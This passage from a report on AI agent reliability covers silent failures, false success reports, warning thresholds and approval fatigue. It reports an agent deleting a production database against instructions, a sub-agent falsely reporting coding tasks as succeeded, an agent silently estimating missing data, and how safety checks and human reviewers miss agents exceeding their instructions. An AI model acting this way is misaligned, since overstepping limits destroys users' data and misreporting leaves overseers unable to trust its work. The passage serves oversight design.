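The wholesaler could check more of the delivery route by copying every report to a mailbox that the monitor reads. The monitor would count a report as delivered only if an email arrived with the right date and a total. This would catch an empty message, which can pass every earlier check, but it would not detect a spam filter that affects only the director's email.

### False reports from live systems

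Probably the best-known recent agent incident occurred in July 2025, when an AI coding assistant sold by Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). A check outside the model could have blocked the command. Three less famous cases reveal more about how agent systems come to misreport their own work.

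The first is a digest from Wu's assistant analyzing a "platform crisis" that never happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The records showed that a malformed character in some web text had cut off a request to a model, which returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error messages into the same output that the next step read as data. A second model, asked to find patterns across about 290 notes, received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" and turned them into industry news. All the automated tests passed. Wu considers the most important fix a very small change that sends diagnostic messages to a separate output.

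In the second case, the model call for a weekly review failed, so a backup script sent some leftover headings as the review. The status file still recorded that a model had written it, because the code always set that field to "true". The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. A better model would not have prevented the false record, because ordinary code produced it.

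The third case comes from Springdrift, where a main agent delegates programming to a second agent. Four of five such tasks came back as "succeeded", but the second agent had only written about the code it was going to run. The main agent discovered this by comparing several failed attempts in the logs. Brady's evidence is the main agent's own written analysis, and Brady did not systematically check the accuracy of such analyses. Springdrift's logs were also unreliable at times. Ten days later, the main agent found runs listed as "pending" with no text processed, although their tools had returned data. It traced this to a missing step in the code that closes a run's record, and Brady reports that the diagnosis was exact.

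Wu documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks, which went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's messages caught about 70% of the failures, often from small clues such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. That is partly a result of how Wu chose the cases, since a fault that a test catches in time never becomes a silent incident. The 70% estimate is still a good reason to have someone read the output regularly, and Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week for it.

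Wu also asked whether the automated rules that existed before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. None would have caught an incident fully, and two would have given a partial warning. The rules added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents. Wu and an AI assistant ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper together, so nobody independent has checked these judgments.

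### What surveys of working agents add

A report on one system can't show whether other companies have the same problems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. The most common top priority was core technical performance (38%), which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to serve more users.

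In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. In every interviewed team that used a model as a judge, experts reviewed the answers the judge rated with low confidence, and people also checked a random sample of those it rated with high confidence.

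A job that finishes before anyone arrives at work loses some of this protection. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work while nobody waited for the answer, and some processed requests in overnight batches. A person may still check the result in the morning, but only if a report arrived.

The interviews and the survey took place between April and November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Pan and colleagues also warn that their sample probably over-represents people from the researchers' own professional networks, and that the percentages are not fixed estimates for the whole industry. The survey covers how teams build and check agents, so it doesn't provide the missing failure rate either.

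An agent's reliability does not necessarily improve as much as its capability. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models released over two years. They measured whether an agent gave the same result when it repeated a task, could handle faults and reworded instructions, and could identify when it was likely to be wrong. These scores improved much less than accuracy did. The tests used benchmark tasks rather than live systems, and the strongest current models are newer than those tested.

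### Failures that nobody noticed

Every field report leaves out the failures that nobody noticed. Wu included only incidents that had been found and fully investigated, so any fault still undetected when the study ended is missing, and the longest time a fault went undetected may exceed 60 days. Anderson reports no production incidents from automated fixes in Hive's first week, but a fault like the backup failure Wu describes could easily go unnoticed for a week.

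A system with better monitoring may report more failures than one with worse monitoring. If a wholesaler installs a missed-run monitor on a job scheduled for Mondays and the number of recorded failures rises from zero to three a year, the job may be no less reliable than before.

An operator can roughly estimate how many mistakes go unnoticed by planting some in test reports. Suppose a colleague who normally reads the reports catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, or 60%, and catches 9 real ones over the same period. If real mistakes are equally easy to spot, there were about 15 of them, and the colleague missed about 6. The true number is probably higher, because planted mistakes tend to be easier to find than real ones.

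## Evidence on what showing errors costs the user

When a check finds something suspicious in the Monday report, the harness can either warn the sales director or not. If the failure is real and she isn't warned, she may order stock based on a false total. But if warnings are frequent and mostly false alarms, each one takes up her time, and she will probably stop reading them.

### When a warning is worth sending

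Let *p* be the probability that the run has failed, given what the harness knows. Let *M* be the cost of a missed failure and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The harness should therefore warn when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

The two sides are equal at the threshold

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the director spends 10 minutes checking a false alarm, while the company loses the equivalent of 190 minutes by acting on a wrong total. The threshold for sending a warning is then 10/(10 + 190), or 5%, so a warning can be worth sending even if it is wrong nine times out of ten. If a wrong total took only 10 minutes to fix, the threshold would be 50%.

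This assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss. If the director overlooks half of the real warnings, and the false ones still cause the same loss, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 95), or 9.5%. When people pay less attention to warnings, an error has to be more likely before the harness should interrupt them.

The rule is a special case of one that Horvitz developed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants help. In those terms, *F* is the value lost by acting when the user doesn't want help, and *M* is the value lost by not acting when the user does.

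Horvitz pointed out that the threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive, and falls when she is in a hurry and missing the help would do more harm. LookOut could also ask the user a question, which was the best choice at middling probabilities, or wait for a less distracting moment. LookOut inferred what people wanted and did not look for failures, so the paper supports the reasoning but doesn't measure how much an agent's warnings burden the user.

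### Why most warnings can be wrong

An operator who buys a detector that catches 82.4% of faulty runs might expect most of its warnings to be right. That is the rate for the model judge that saw consistency-test results in Dip and colleagues' trials, and it also flagged 13.9% of clean runs. Whether its warnings are mostly right depends on how common faults are:

| Faulty runs | Correct warnings per 1,000 runs | False warnings per 1,000 runs | Warnings that are correct |
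|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 206 | 104 | 66% |
| One in twenty | 41 | 132 | 24% |
| One in a hundred | 8 | 138 | 6% |

If one run in a hundred is faulty, the director will get seven or eight warnings a year from her weekly report, and a correct one about every 2.3 years. About 6% of the warnings will then be correct, just above the 5% needed to make them worth sending. But after two years of false alarms she may well overlook half of the correct warnings. That would raise the threshold to 9.5%, and the warnings would no longer be worth sending.

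If one run in four is faulty, 44 of every 1,000 runs are faulty but get no warning, so about 6% of the reports without a warning are wrong. That is also above the 5% threshold, so she should check every report until someone fixes the database.

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of warnings far more than catching more faults does. If one run in a hundred were faulty, a detector that caught every fault but still flagged 13.9% of clean runs would be right in 7% of its warnings. A detector that caught 82.4% of faults and flagged only 1% of clean runs would be right in 45%.

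A low false alarm rate is hard to establish, however. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its warnings could be right. Assumed rates can be even less accurate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) first assumed a judge that would catch 90% of failures and flag 2% of good runs. A real model caught 54.8% of failures and flagged 5.2% of good runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, that difference would lower the share of correct warnings from about 70% to 36%.

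Low warning rates also add up over a run. Panthi and Abdelfattah applied their learned rules to recorded replies from real tools, with no planted faults, and the rules flagged 0.80% of the replies. At that rate, an agent that made 20 calls would trigger at least one flag in about 15% of its runs if flags were spread randomly across calls. The flags came from only 54 of 427 tools, so warnings would be concentrated in jobs that use those tools. Some of the flags were correct, because the reply contained an error that the service had reported as a success.

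### What permission prompts show about fatigue

Coding agents repeatedly interrupt users to ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. The company calls users' gradual loss of attention to the prompts "approval fatigue".

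The users who approved 97% of commands may still have been reading them, since most commands are harmless. They did reject 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before it started work. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

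Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly. The early rate of 17% was already low, so tiredness within a session can explain only some of the misses.

Another likely cause is that the prompts say too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction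 Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products consist of a single line like this one. Reports of damage can't show how often prompts prevented it, but they do show how a user can see a warning and still not learn what is at risk. Likewise, "API consistency check failed" would mean little to the sales director. "Only 100 of last week's 200 orders arrived, so there is no total yet" would explain what is wrong and what it affects.

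Software can also treat a habit as a preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. A harness would make this mistake if it stopped showing a warning because the director had dismissed it five times.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people more often can make an agent less safe. For a rough calculation using Anthropic's rates, suppose a person refuses 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If an agent runs 100 commands, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, asking about every command would stop 1.1 dangerous ones on average. A filter that halved the number of prompts but kept nine of the ten dangerous commands would stop 1.5, even though the tenth would run without anyone seeing it. If the filter dropped prompts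 at random instead, asking about every command would be safer.

Medicine has a longer record of the same problem, known there as alert fatigue. *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper on wearable health devices, cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of warnings about drug interactions and similar alerts. Many of those alerts may have been irrelevant to the patient, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. Alerts also have different consequences for a clinician with a patient waiting than for a sales director reading an email. The figures suggest that people will dismiss frequent warnings, but they can't be used to set an alarm rate for agents.

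### What people miss when nothing warns them

Leaving users to find errors themselves works poorly too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the basic checks and came with a comment explaining the problem, and in two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

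Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect 35 times and failed to recognise it five times.

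The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the billing task, so the average of 39% applies only to these defects. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

If seeing an error makes people more alert, the effect fades too quickly to justify showing the director harmless errors. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the second group contained just six people. Participants also did about equally well whether they met the silent defect before or after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

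Showing people the evidence behind an answer can change how much they trust it without making them better at judging whether it is correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to decide whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The employees had the agent's ordinary list of steps and screenshots for every task. For half of the tasks, they also had a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence.

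| Measure | Ordinary display | With checklist and links | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. All of these estimates are uncertain because they come from only 12 people. The estimate for accuracy is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. But the rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is worrying, and the checklist's design may explain it. The checklist showed a green tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. A row of ticks probably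 encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence.

An earlier study in the same series had a more promising result when it compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with cited text, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Still, participants valued seeing what the agent had failed to find. In the first study of the series, an agent that couldn't find an aquarium's youth ticket price often estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed. The agent could have informed the rest with a line reading "youth price not found; estimated".

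Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to rate written scenarios covering 23 kinds of agent failure. They expected failures that seemed more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated needless requests for permission among the least serious, at 1.93 out of 5. This suggests that *F* is small compared with *M*, but participants rated a single request, not dozens in a day. Participants often responded to an agent's false reports by checking its work by hand from then on. The burden of a missed failure should include that extra checking, which may continue long after someone has corrected the original mistake.

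### Six ways to show a failure

A warning in the director's inbox is only one of the options.

| Option | Example where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silent retry with a log entry | The database was locked and answered on the second try | A recurring fault may go unnoticed |
| Note in the result | The total is complete but comes from Sunday night's backup | Readers skip a note that appears every week |
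| Partial answer marked as partial | The director wants a list of large orders, and half of them have arrived | Someone may copy the figures without the label |
| Digest for the operator | Four jobs needed retries this week | It arrives too late for anything urgent |
| Immediate alert | The report is missing and the meeting starts at 08:00 | False alarms interrupt people |
| Halt | A payment may or may not have gone through | A false alarm stops good work |

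If a failure changed the result, whoever relies on the result needs to be told in the same message. On the Monday with the missing orders, the harness should first request the other 100. If it can't get them, halting is better than reporting a partial total, because $32,000 is of no use to someone who wants the week's sales. However, halting can also withhold correct answers, as Dip and colleagues' harness did in some cases. The harness should also alert the director when it halts, because the director can't tell from an empty inbox whether the job halted or never ran.

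tianpan.co's *Graceful Tool-Call Failure*, a blog post, makes the case for partial answers. A weather tool that has today's conditions but no forecast should return the conditions and say why the forecast is missing. The post also recommends showing retries as they happen ("attempt 2 of 3"), so that people don't give up on a run that would have succeeded. It offers no data for either suggestion. The first seems sound wherever the available part is useful by itself. The second makes sense for someone waiting at a screen but does nothing for a job that runs before anyone is at work.

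A log entry alone isn't enough when an error has changed the result. Zapier, which connects agents to other companies' apps, warns in its documentation that some client programs don't show the details when a tool call fails. Zapier's server still records the request, the values used and the reason for the failure, but to find them the user has to open a dashboard, select the right server and look through a history that may include calls from several clients. That is reasonable for an operator investigating a known fault, but a director who has received a total presented confidently has no reason to look.

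The absence of a warning means little unless the check could have raised one. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a service that extracts values from datasheets and then searches the source for each quoted value. The service raises a flag only if the search crashes. If the search runs but doesn't find the value, the user sees no warning, just as when the value is there.

The harness can also make false alarms less disruptive by sending them to the agent before the user. When Anthropic's automated check blocks a command, it sends the reason back to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm normally leads to just one retry. The system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the run if nobody is there to ask. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic's fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5%, and a slower second check reduced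 that to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The wholesaler could apply the same idea to its report. If recounting the orders takes the equivalent of six seconds and would expose the failure, a recount is worthwhile once the chance of a failure exceeds about 0.05%, compared with 5% for disturbing the director. The harness can then recount even when a failure is very unlikely, and write to her only when the recount finds one.

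### Whether to mention errors the agent recovered from

The main argument for keeping recovered errors out of the report is that reading about them uses up attention the director may need for a real failure. For example, if the database was locked at 07:00 but opened again 30 seconds later and returned all 200 orders, the lock didn't affect her total.

The argument for disclosing an error even after the harness appears to have recovered is that the recovery may have failed. When Dip and colleagues let software repair suspicious counts, the software marked 49 wrong counts as verified. A fallback can also change the meaning of a result. For example, a total from Sunday night's backup may be correct for that night but leave out a cancellation from early Monday. A reader who knows about the backup can ask for a fresh total. Kaynar and colleagues point out that people or programs that later use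 the agent's output can recover from a failure the agent reports, but not from one it hides behind a confident answer.

None of the experiments above compared people who saw recovered errors with people who didn't, so whether to show these errors depends on weighing the arguments. The case for hiding an error is strong when the same request succeeded on a later try and the result passed every check that a run without errors must pass. The locked database meets that test, but the backup doesn't because the data came from somewhere else. Neither does a payment that the harness repeated after a timeout without confirming what happened to the first attempt.

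The operator should get a record of every recovered error, including those not reported to the director. A weekly digest interrupts nobody and can reveal a recurring lock before retries start to fail.

If the director does need a note, its wording matters. "An error occurred and was resolved" would probably make her more confident without giving her anything to check, like the green ticks. "Orders as of Sunday 23:00; later cancellations not included" lets her decide whether the missing cancellations matter for her meeting.
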